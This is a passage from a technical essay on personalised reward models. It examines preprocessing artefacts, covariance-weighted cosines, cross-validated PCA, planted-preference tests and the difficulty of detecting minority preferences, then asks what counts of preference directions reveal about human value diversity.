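An analyst can detect preprocessing that adds brackets only to rejected responses by randomly swapping the chosen and rejected responses in the raw data and rerunning the preprocessing. The program again adds brackets to whichever response is now labelled as rejected, so accuracy stays near 98% even though the labels are meaningless. Scrambling the labels after computing the embeddings would miss the error, because the brackets would then be on the chosen response in half the pairs and accuracy would fall to the 50% expected from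 random labels. A simpler check is to enter the same response as both chosen and rejected. Any difference between the two embeddings must come from the preprocessing.

Artefacts can also come from the data. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025), an ordinary reward model's scores correlated strongly with response length, and less strongly with tone and sycophancy. A preference for length may reflect what people want or a habit of the raters, and held-out choices from the same raters can't distinguish the two. Eldagla and colleagues found that length explained little in Community Alignment, where the preferred response had more words in only 50.8% of 66,540 held-out pairs.

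A direction's name can be unreliable even if the direction is real. Eldagla and colleagues named directions by comparing them with concept vectors, each computed from pairs of texts that a language model wrote to differ in one quality. When two different language models wrote the texts from identical prompts, the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine of only 0.67. For repetition, the cosine was −0.25, which puts the vectors about 104 degrees apart. Half of one model's texts gave nearly the same vector as the other half, so sampling noise doesn't explain the difference between models.

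### Different vectors, nearly the same scores

Fitting the model separately to two groups of people shows whether a direction depends on who was in the sample. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment users into two halves and fitted a shared direction to each. The cosine between the directions was only 0.372, an angle of about 68 degrees. But the two directions' scores for held-out pairs had a correlation of 0.924, and the first half's direction predicted 67.0% of the second half's choices, compared with 67.2% for the second half's own direction.

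The two results are compatible because an ordinary cosine weights every direction in the embedding equally, while scores depend mostly on directions in which responses vary. Suppose each vector consists of a part that both halves share and a part unrelated to the other half's. A cosine of 0.372 means the shared part has about 37% of the squared length. The scores will correlate at 0.924 if responses have about 20 times as much variance along the shared part as along the rest. In a spectrum proportional to 1/k, the first direction has 20 times the variance of the twentieth, so a ratio of 20 isn't extreme. Training data also only weakly constrain directions in which responses barely differ, so the two fits can easily disagree there.

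A better measure weights each direction by how much the responses vary along it. With C = E[zzᵀ], the covariance-weighted cosine between v and w is

vᵀCw / √(vᵀCv × wᵀCw).

This is the correlation between the score gaps that v and w give to the same pairs, if the order of the two responses is random. For the four difference vectors from the first section, C has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have an ordinary cosine of 0 but a covariance-weighted cosine of 4/√(5 × 5) = 0.8.

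Removing a small part of a vector can also change its scores substantially. The shared direction for Community Alignment had a cosine of 0.055 with the original reward head, so only 0.3% of its squared length lay along the head. When Eldagla and colleagues removed that part, the correlation between the direction's scores and the head's scores fell from 0.75 to 0.08, and the direction's accuracy fell from 70.5% to 66.3%. (These figures come from a different fit from the one that gave the 67% above.) They write that removing it did not change the accuracy, which is roughly true for PRISM, where accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.9%, but not for Community Alignment.

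These correlations imply that Community Alignment responses vary roughly 370 times as much along the reward head as along the rest of the shared direction. On PRISM the ratio is about 100. This fits the earlier suggestion that training a reward model increases variance along its reward direction.

The covariance-weighted cosine depends on the responses used to compute C, so an analyst should identify them. The shared directions from PRISM and Community Alignment had an ordinary cosine of 0.03 and a score correlation of 0.61. On Community Alignment, the PRISM direction got 59.8% of pairs right, below the original reward head's 63.6%. Two rewards that agree on today's responses could also disagree if developers train a chatbot on one of them, because training may produce responses that vary in directions where the rewards differ.

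Stability can be misleading for personal directions. Across training and test splits, people's full preference vectors had an average cosine of 0.865, the same as the shared direction's. They were stable because they consisted almost entirely of the shared direction. To check whether anything personal is stable, an analyst has to compare the deviations δᵢ after multiplying them by V.

### Variance that repeats

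Cross-validated PCA checks whether the variance along a direction appears again in a second measurement. Carsen Stringer, Marius Pachitariu and co-authors introduced it in 2019 to study the visual cortex of mice. They showed the mice thousands of images twice and recorded about 10,000 neurons. For preference vectors, the two measurements could come from two halves of each person's choices:

1. Fit a preference vector to each half, giving xᵢ and yᵢ for person i. Subtract the average across people from each set.
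2. Compute the principal components u₁, u₂ and so on from the first set only.
3. For each component, average (xᵢ·uₖ)(yᵢ·uₖ) across people.

The result estimates how much of the variance along uₖ repeats across the two halves. If the errors in the halves are independent, the estimate averages zero for a component that contains only noise, however large its eigenvalue.

In the earlier example, 941 people differ along one direction with θ = 3. The first component's eigenvalue is barely above the noise edge, but if the noise variance in each half is 1, its cross-validated variance under the spiked model is about θ − γ/θ = 1.55. Pure noise would give about 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the difference between people is obvious. The estimate is below the true value of 3 because the sample component points partly in the wrong direction.

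Like the classical estimate of between-user covariance, the method uses the covariance between two measurements. But it doesn't compute that matrix's eigenvalues, so it avoids the pairs of false positive and negative eigenvalues described earlier. It also doesn't need a flat noise level.

Variance that repeats across measurements isn't necessarily preference. People who ask only for code will do so in both halves of their data, and the brackets in LoRe's preprocessing would have appeared in every measurement. For pooled embeddings, the second measurement would have to use new responses from the same chatbots, as described earlier.

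The method also does not always give a count of signal directions. Stringer and co-authors found that the repeatable variance in the mouse recordings fell smoothly with rank k, roughly in proportion to 1/k. A smoothly declining spectrum can therefore be mostly signal, with no rank beyond which noise dominates.

### Planting a known preference

A method may find no differences between people because there are none or because it couldn't have detected them. Adding a known difference to the data and checking whether the method finds it helps to tell which.

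Eldagla and colleagues first simulated 60 users whose tastes combined ten concepts. The users disagreed on 37% of the distinct pairs, so no single reward could satisfy them all. A single direction shared by all users predicted 52% of held-out choices correctly, while directions fitted to each user predicted 91%. Even in these favourable conditions, the method matched only about half of the users to their own true direction rather than someone else's.

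They then planted a disagreement in the real PRISM embeddings, with 15 pairs per user. They replaced each difference vector's component along a chosen direction with a fixed amount, positive for one group of users and negative for the other. The amount was half the median length of a difference vector. Accuracy rose from 54% without the planted signal to 83% with it. People's own directions were 88% accurate, compared with 57% for a single direction. The results were similar for a random direction and for directions representing confidence and fluency.

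The small number of choices per person in PRISM therefore doesn't prevent the method from finding a strong disagreement. But the planted disagreement was very strong. If the embeddings varied equally in all 4,096 directions, a typical difference vector would have about 1/64 of its length along any given direction, and the planted amount was 32 times that. Every choice also agreed with its group's preference, whereas real people are inconsistent. Eldagla and colleagues tested only one other nonzero strength, which was eight times larger. The results therefore don't rule out weaker preferences, as they acknowledge. They also note that they used only one reward model to compute embeddings.

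A rough calculation shows what they could have missed. Suppose the shared part of the reward predicts 67% of choices, and the personal part contributes 20% as much variance to the score gaps as the shared part does. Knowing everyone's personal weights exactly would then raise accuracy by about 1.8 points. Fitted weights that captured only a tenth of the personal variance would raise it by about 0.2 points. The result for Community Alignment had a standard deviation of 0.19 points, so a gain that small could easily go unnoticed. People could therefore differ substantially even though the personal terms appear useless.

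A more informative version would plant signals of several strengths. The analyst could keep the real embeddings, simulate each choice from the shared reward plus a personal part of known variance, and run the whole analysis again. Repeating this with smaller and smaller personal parts would show the weakest difference the method finds in, say, 80% of runs. That figure should accompany any claim that people don't differ.

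### Studies that report personal gains

Several studies do report that personal rewards predict choices better than a pooled one. The table compares their accuracies with the Community Alignment result. "Summaries" refers to the TL;DR dataset, in which paid workers chose between summaries of Reddit posts.

| Method | Choices | Pooled | Personal | Main complication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | PRISM | 62.5% | 71.0% | Preprocessing error |
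| LoRe | Summaries, 150 pairs per person | 63.7% | 66.5% | Fewer training pairs than coordinates |
| VRF | PRISM | 60.1% | 61.8% | The methods also use different losses |
| VRF | Summaries, 150 pairs per person | 60.9% | 62.9% | The methods also use different losses |
| PAL | Summaries, relabelled by length | 58.9% | 92.8% | Planted disagreement |
| Reward Basis Decomposition | Community Alignment | 67% | 67% | Weak differences not excluded |

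The large gain for PAL comes from a planted signal, not from people's own choices. Chen and colleagues used a version of the summaries data in which a majority always prefers the longer summary and a minority always prefers the shorter one. PAL passed this test, reaching 91.6% accuracy with only 10 choices from each new person.

LoRe's result on the original summaries is harder to dismiss, because the error in the released code concerned conversation data and may not have affected this result. But LoRe's advantage over the pooled head fell from 5.6 points with 100 pairs per person to 2.8 points with 150. If the advantage came from learning individual tastes, more data per person should have increased it. With 20 people in the training set, the pooled head had 4,096 weights and only 2,000 or 3,000 pairs to fit, few enough to memorise, so part of LoRe's advantage may come from overfitting less.

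Lee and colleagues developed Variational Reward Factorization (VRF) and compared it with PReF, LoRe and others. VRF represents each person's preferences as a probability distribution and gives less weight to uncertain estimates. Its gains of 1.7 and 2.0 points are the best evidence here that personal rewards help with real choices. However, VRF also replaces the usual Bradley-Terry loss. When they restored that loss and kept the personal weights, accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2%, below the pooled model, and accuracy on the summaries was 61.1%, almost the same as the pooled model.

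VRF also infers a person's weights partly from the content of the texts they judged, so the weights could reflect the topics people ask about as well as their tastes. Giving each person the weights of someone with similar prompts would help separate the two.

A better pooled model can improve accuracy as much as personalisation does. Raj's pooled model with 7 billion parameters was about 3 points more accurate on PRISM than a version with 0.5 billion. The pooled baselines in *P-GenRM* (2026), with 8 and 70 billion parameters, both scored about 63% on PRISM. VRF's personal rewards, which used a model with 0.6 billion parameters, scored lower, although the studies split the data differently. Training an entirely separate reward adapter for each person works less well. In *EXACT* (2026), such adapters scored between 50% and 59% on PRISM, depending on the base model.

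How the choices were collected also matters. Chen and colleagues point out that the summaries data came from workers who followed strict rubrics, which should suppress personal taste. Community Alignment was designed to capture personal taste. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the dataset's 3,603 annotators were told to follow their own opinions. They made a median of 67 comparisons each. The 200 people whom Eldagla and colleagues analysed had a median of 225 pairs, so they were unusually active and may not represent the rest.

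The most direct test is to let people use the resulting chatbots. *PRISM-X* invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to talk to four models without knowing which was which. One was trained on everyone's pooled PRISM choices, and another also learned personal parameters for each participant. People preferred these two models to the other two, an untuned model and one that received a description of the participant in its prompt. But the personal model was only marginally better than the pooled one. Participants' tastes may have changed in two years, which would make the personal model look less useful than it was at first. The pooled model could also adapt to some differences between people without knowing who they were, by learning which responses suit which kinds of prompt.

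## What a count of directions says about value diversity

Papers that count preference directions often draw conclusions about people from the count. Some conclude that values are diverse because there are many directions, or shared because there are few. Others say a certain number of dimensions can represent everyone, or label a direction with a name such as "safety". All these claims need evidence beyond the count.

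### Many directions and diverse values

Directions show that values are diverse only if they come from differences between people and those differences concern values. The spectrum of pooled difference vectors fails the first requirement because it barely depends on what anyone chose.

The number of directions also doesn't measure how much people disagree. Suppose rewards have a part that everyone shares and a personal part that varies along 20 directions, whose total variance is a tenth of the shared part's. If people always choose the response with the higher score, two random people would rank about 14% of pairs differently. If people instead fall into two camps that differ along one direction, with as much variance as the shared part, people in opposite camps would disagree about half of all pairs. The count also doesn't show how important the disagreements are, since they could be about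 the use of emoji or about advice on suicide.

The directions with the most variance in an embedding may have little to do with values. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, clustered a language model's activations for 6,637 questions in ten policy areas, such as gun control and medical ethics. In every area the best number of clusters was two, and the clusters separated questions by format, such as yes-or-no versus open-ended, and by breadth of topic. Yet classifiers trained on labelled climate questions detected fairly well which values a question raised. Pan and colleagues conclude that information about values lies in directions with low variance. But values could vary smoothly without forming clusters, so the failure of clustering alone doesn't show that PCA would miss them.

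Even when people's preferences differ, the reason may not be their values. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, used a language model to classify the reasons PRISM participants gave for their preferences in conversations about values or controversial topics. Only 11.4% mentioned agreement with a response's values, compared with 55.7% for helpfulness and 29.5% for factual accuracy. The figure for values was no higher (10.4%) among the quarter of pairs whose responses differed most in values. People don't write down every reason, so values may matter more than these figures suggest. But a direction of disagreement in PRISM could easily reflect how much detail people want.

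Some ratings may not express a preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), one PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Random inconsistency only adds noise, but inconsistent raters can also differ systematically from consistent ones. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of annotators rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale than the more consistent half did. A direction that separates strict from lenient raters could therefore partly reflect how carefully people rate. Some of the 13-point gap may be a ceiling effect, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

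Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that people can interpret the same question differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Their choices would differ consistently, and personal directions would predict those choices on new prompts, even though clearer instructions might remove the disagreement.

### Few directions and shared values

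A small number of directions is evidence that people agree only if disagreement could have shown up in the data. If the responses people compare all express the same values, their choices can't reveal how their own values differ.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, who chose between responses selected to express opposite values. The responses varied along two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression. People within each country differed widely on both. Some of this spread must be chance, since each person saw only about seven prompts per dimension. If everyone picked at random among responses scored 0, 0.5 and 1, their average scores would still have a standard deviation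 of about 0.15.

The paper also reports how 21 language models answered the same prompts. In English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. When a model generated four responses to a prompt, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking a model for four responses that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

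The share of response sets that contain a traditional response could greatly affect a count of directions. In the earlier example, 200 users judged 1,000 pairs. If 15% of response sets contain exactly one traditional response, half the pairs from those sets include it, or about 75 pairs. Two equal camps, one traditional and one secular, would have to split about 59/41 on those pairs to be detectable. If the share were 60%, there would be 300 such pairs, and a 54/46 split would be enough. The same people could therefore appear to agree or disagree depending on how a developer generated the responses.

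Existing datasets may also contain little information about many specific values. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) searched six public preference datasets for pairs that differed on each of 66 values drawn from Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how its models should behave. They could assemble separate sets of 4,000 pairs for only 49 of the values.

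### Why small groups vanish first

Even with suitable responses, a test of the between-user covariance can miss a minority. Suppose a share ε of users have a preference vector that differs from everyone else's by a distance δ. The population average lies εδ from the majority and (1 − ε)δ from the minority, so the variance along the line between them is

(1 − ε)(εδ)² + ε((1 − ε)δ)² = ε(1 − ε)δ².

For two equal halves this is δ²/4. For a 5% minority at the same distance, it is only 0.0475δ².

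If the estimation error has variance 1 in every direction, this variance has to exceed the detection threshold √(d/n), so

δ > (d/n)^(1/4) / √(ε(1 − ε)).

With n = 941 users and d = 4,096 dimensions, √(d/n) is 2.09. The table gives the smallest detectable δ, measured in standard deviations of the estimation error along one direction.

| Minority share | People in the minority | Smallest detectable δ | Relative to equal halves |
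|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 470 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 188 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 94 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| 5% | 47 | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 9 | 14.5 | 5.0 |

To be detected, a 5% minority must be about 2.3 times as far from the rest as two equal halves must be from each other. For a minority with share ε, this ratio is 1/(2√(ε(1 − ε))), whatever the number of users or dimensions. Equal halves become detectable at a distance of δ = 2.9. To detect a 5% minority at that distance, a study would need about 26,000 users, or about five times as many choices from each of the 941 users.

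Undetected groups can together make up much of the population. Suppose half the users have the same preferences and the other half belong to ten groups of 5%, each of which differs from the mainstream by δ = 5 in its own perpendicular direction. The largest excess variance is 0.05 × 25 = 1.25, below the threshold of 2.09. An analyst would find no directions of difference, even though half the users disagree with the mainstream.

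Knowing who belongs to a group helps a lot, because the analyst can then compare the group's average preference vector with everyone else's. For the 5% minority at δ = 2.9, the squared distance between the two averages would be about four standard deviations above what noise produces. The analyst should choose the groups in advance and compare people who asked about similar things.

These results weaken the case for justifying a single reward model with a null result. A single reward fitted to everyone lies near the average preference vector, which is 19 times as far from a 5% minority as from the majority. The people it serves worst are thus also the hardest for the test to detect. Average accuracy can also obscure poor performance for a small group. If a single reward were 17 points less accurate for the minority than for everyone else, overall accuracy would fall by less than one point.

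If the minority is small, a single reward has a small average error, since the average squared distance from the population mean is the same ε(1 − ε)δ² that the spectrum measures. A developer could use this to justify a single reward, but doing so means accepting a worse fit for the minority and doesn't show that people agree.

### Can a few dimensions represent everyone?

To show that k dimensions are enough, we need choices made by new, real people and evidence that adding more dimensions wouldn't help any sizeable group. The elbow at six dimensions in the PReF study can't show this, because a language model played the participants.

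A few dimensions can't represent every possible set of preferences. If each person's reward is a weighted sum of k base rewards, only some rankings of the responses are possible. Thomas Cover published a formula for the maximum number of these rankings in 1967. Ten responses have 3,628,800 possible rankings. Two base rewards can produce at most 90 of them, and six can produce at most 557,640, or 15%.

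*Error in the Euclidean Preference Model* (Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre, 2022) studies a related model, which places people and alternatives in a space and assumes that each person prefers whatever is nearer. Ranking by a linear reward is the limiting case in which the person is very far from the alternatives. The paper builds on a 2007 result by Anna Bogomolnaia and Jean-François Laslier that representing every possible set of rankings takes nearly as many dimensions as there are people or alternatives, whichever is fewer. One reason is that rotated rankings are hard to represent in few dimensions. The three rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B need two dimensions, and k rotated rankings of k alternatives need at least k − 1.

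Thorburn and colleagues proved that when there are far fewer dimensions than people and alternatives, a model can fail to represent almost all possible sets of rankings exactly. In some cases, even the best approximation to a new person's ranking would get at least 7% of pairs wrong on average. But they assume that every ranking is equally likely, as if people had no tastes in common. Reward models also get about a third of real choices wrong, so a 7% error is probably not their main limitation. The theory implies that no small number of dimensions works for every population, but a few could still be enough for a real one.

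If three groups rank three responses in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, the majority's preferences form a cycle, which disappears if each group has its own reward. But no reward can represent one person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no matter how many dimensions it uses, because it gives each response a single score. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, by Zhang and colleagues, avoids this by computing the preference directly from two response vectors. For vectors of length 1 in a plane, the preference score is the sine of the angle from one to the other. If A, B and C are 120 degrees apart, each beats the next with a score of 0.87, or a probability of 70%. This model needs only two dimensions to represent a cycle, so the number of dimensions means little unless we know how the model uses them.

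*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* argues that a richer embedding can make cycles a bigger problem. It splits a pooled reward's excess loss into information that the embedding discards and contradictions that no single score can fit. In the three-group cycle, two thirds of people prefer each response to the next. An embedding that can't distinguish two of the responses predicts a 50% preference between them, where the true figure is 33%. Distinguishing all three exposes the contradiction, because the log-odds around the cycle add up to 3 ln 2, or about 2.1, but would have to add up to zero for any set of scores.

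The paper concludes that the best number of dimensions is often intermediate and depends on the dataset. Adding dimensions can't raise the lowest achievable loss, because the scoring head can leave them unused. If the loss rises, the cause must be limited data, imperfect training or a restriction on the head. The number of dimensions that gives the lowest loss is therefore partly a result of the training setup, and isn't a count of people's values.

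### Is a direction a named value?

An analyst who calls a direction "safety" should show that it predicts choices between responses that differ mainly in safety, and that it predicts less well when they differ mainly in something else. Similarity to a concept vector is weaker evidence, because concept vectors overlap. Eldagla and colleagues found that their vectors for "safety" and "values" had a cosine similarity of 0.98, and that their eleven concept vectors had an effective rank of only 3.5. The shared direction aligned with seven of the eleven more closely than random directions did, but the concepts overlap too much for these to count as seven separate findings.

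Naming a single base reward is even less reliable. Eldagla and colleagues point out that, because the base rewards are not unique, one can choose an equivalent set in which one of them has any desired cosine with a concept.

The direction found for a value also depends on the method used to find it. Pan and colleagues computed two directions for each of four values, one that detected whether a question involved the value and one that steered the model to emphasise it. The detecting and steering directions were nearly perpendicular, with cosines of 0.01 to 0.09. The four steering directions were similar to one another, with cosines of 0.70 to 0.85, mostly because they shared a general shift towards opinionated answers.

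Reward heads trained for named qualities can also overlap. The reward model ArmoRM has 19 heads, with names such as helpfulness, correctness, safety and honesty. On 1,600 responses from a public preference dataset, the rank correlation was 0.94 between its helpfulness and correctness scores and 0.86 between its safety and honesty scores, even though the heads' weight vectors were nearly perpendicular. On 200 pairs that differed mainly in helpfulness, the safety head scored the more helpful response higher 71% of the time, and the helpfulness head did so 67% of the time. The names are still somewhat informative, since the safety head was right on 87% to 95% of pairs in two tests of whether a model should refuse.

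A value's description is also a poor guide to how it interacts with other values in training, so two values with similar names may have quite different effects on a model. Liu and colleagues trained models to follow one of 66 values and measured how the models' adherence to the others changed. This change had a correlation of just 0.05 with the similarity of the two values' descriptions, compared with 0.45 for the best measures based on the model's activations.

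### What surveys of values find

Surveys can also be used to study the structure of values, but they don't provide a correct number of directions for a spectrum to match. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz identified ten basic values, including security, tradition and self-direction, and arranged them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. If the ten were evenly spaced and the correlation between any two were the cosine of the angle between them, their correlation matrix would have only two nonzero eigenvalues, both equal to 5, so the ten values would produce just two directions.

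Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, scored about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents on Schwartz's ten values and grouped them into five types. The largest type made up 37% of respondents and the smallest about 10%. The types were regions of a continuum rather than separate clusters. One type, with 24% of respondents, scored low on all ten values, which may partly reflect how those people use rating scales.

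| What was analysed | Structure found |
|---|---|
| Schwartz's theory of basic values | Ten values around a circle |
| World Values Survey, main dimensions | Two dimensions |
| World Values Survey, grouping of respondents | Five types of people |
| Language-model labels for climate questions | Twelve candidate values reduced to four dimensions |
| Eleven concept vectors in a reward model | Effective rank of 3.5 |

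These numbers describe different things. For instance, the four climate dimensions in Pan and colleagues' study reflect which values tend to come up in the same questions, and were calculated without using anyone's preferences. Even with the World Values Survey, researchers get different numbers depending on whether they look for dimensions or types of people.

Answers to general questions about values may also predict specific choices poorly. Yao and colleagues had more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore complete a Schwartz questionnaire and rank the values that mattered in particular situations. The questionnaire predicted which of two values a person would rank higher only 53% of the time, where chance is 50%. The true link may be stronger, because a language model translated people's rankings into Schwartz's categories and could have made errors. People's priorities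 also changed with the topic. On average, they ranked conformity above self-direction in questions about law and justice, and well below it in questions about personal life choices. If a reward model represents a value's priority in each topic as a separate preference, one value could produce several directions.

Some researchers label preference data with values directly. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to assign Schwartz's ten values to judgments about everyday situations, and psychologists agreed with 95% of the labels they checked. Such labels can help interpret a direction, but they can't confirm how many directions there are, because the researchers chose the ten categories in advance.

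Similar answers can also come from different values. Yao and colleagues describe two participants who both wanted to hold media companies responsible for misinformation. One cared mainly about accuracy and the other about social order. Their choices on that question would look the same in any preference matrix.

### What to report beside the count

A paper that counts preference directions should also report:

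- which matrix it decomposed, the effective sample size and the full spectrum
- how the count changes under other reasonable noise models and thresholds
- the smallest difference the test could have detected, for minorities of 5% and 10% as well as for equal halves
- how much better people's own directions predict their new choices than the directions of others with similar prompts
- accuracy for the groups that the shared reward serves worst
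- how often the responses in a pair express different values
- how consistently people answer repeated questions, and what reasons they give
- how it named each direction, and how much the named concepts overlap
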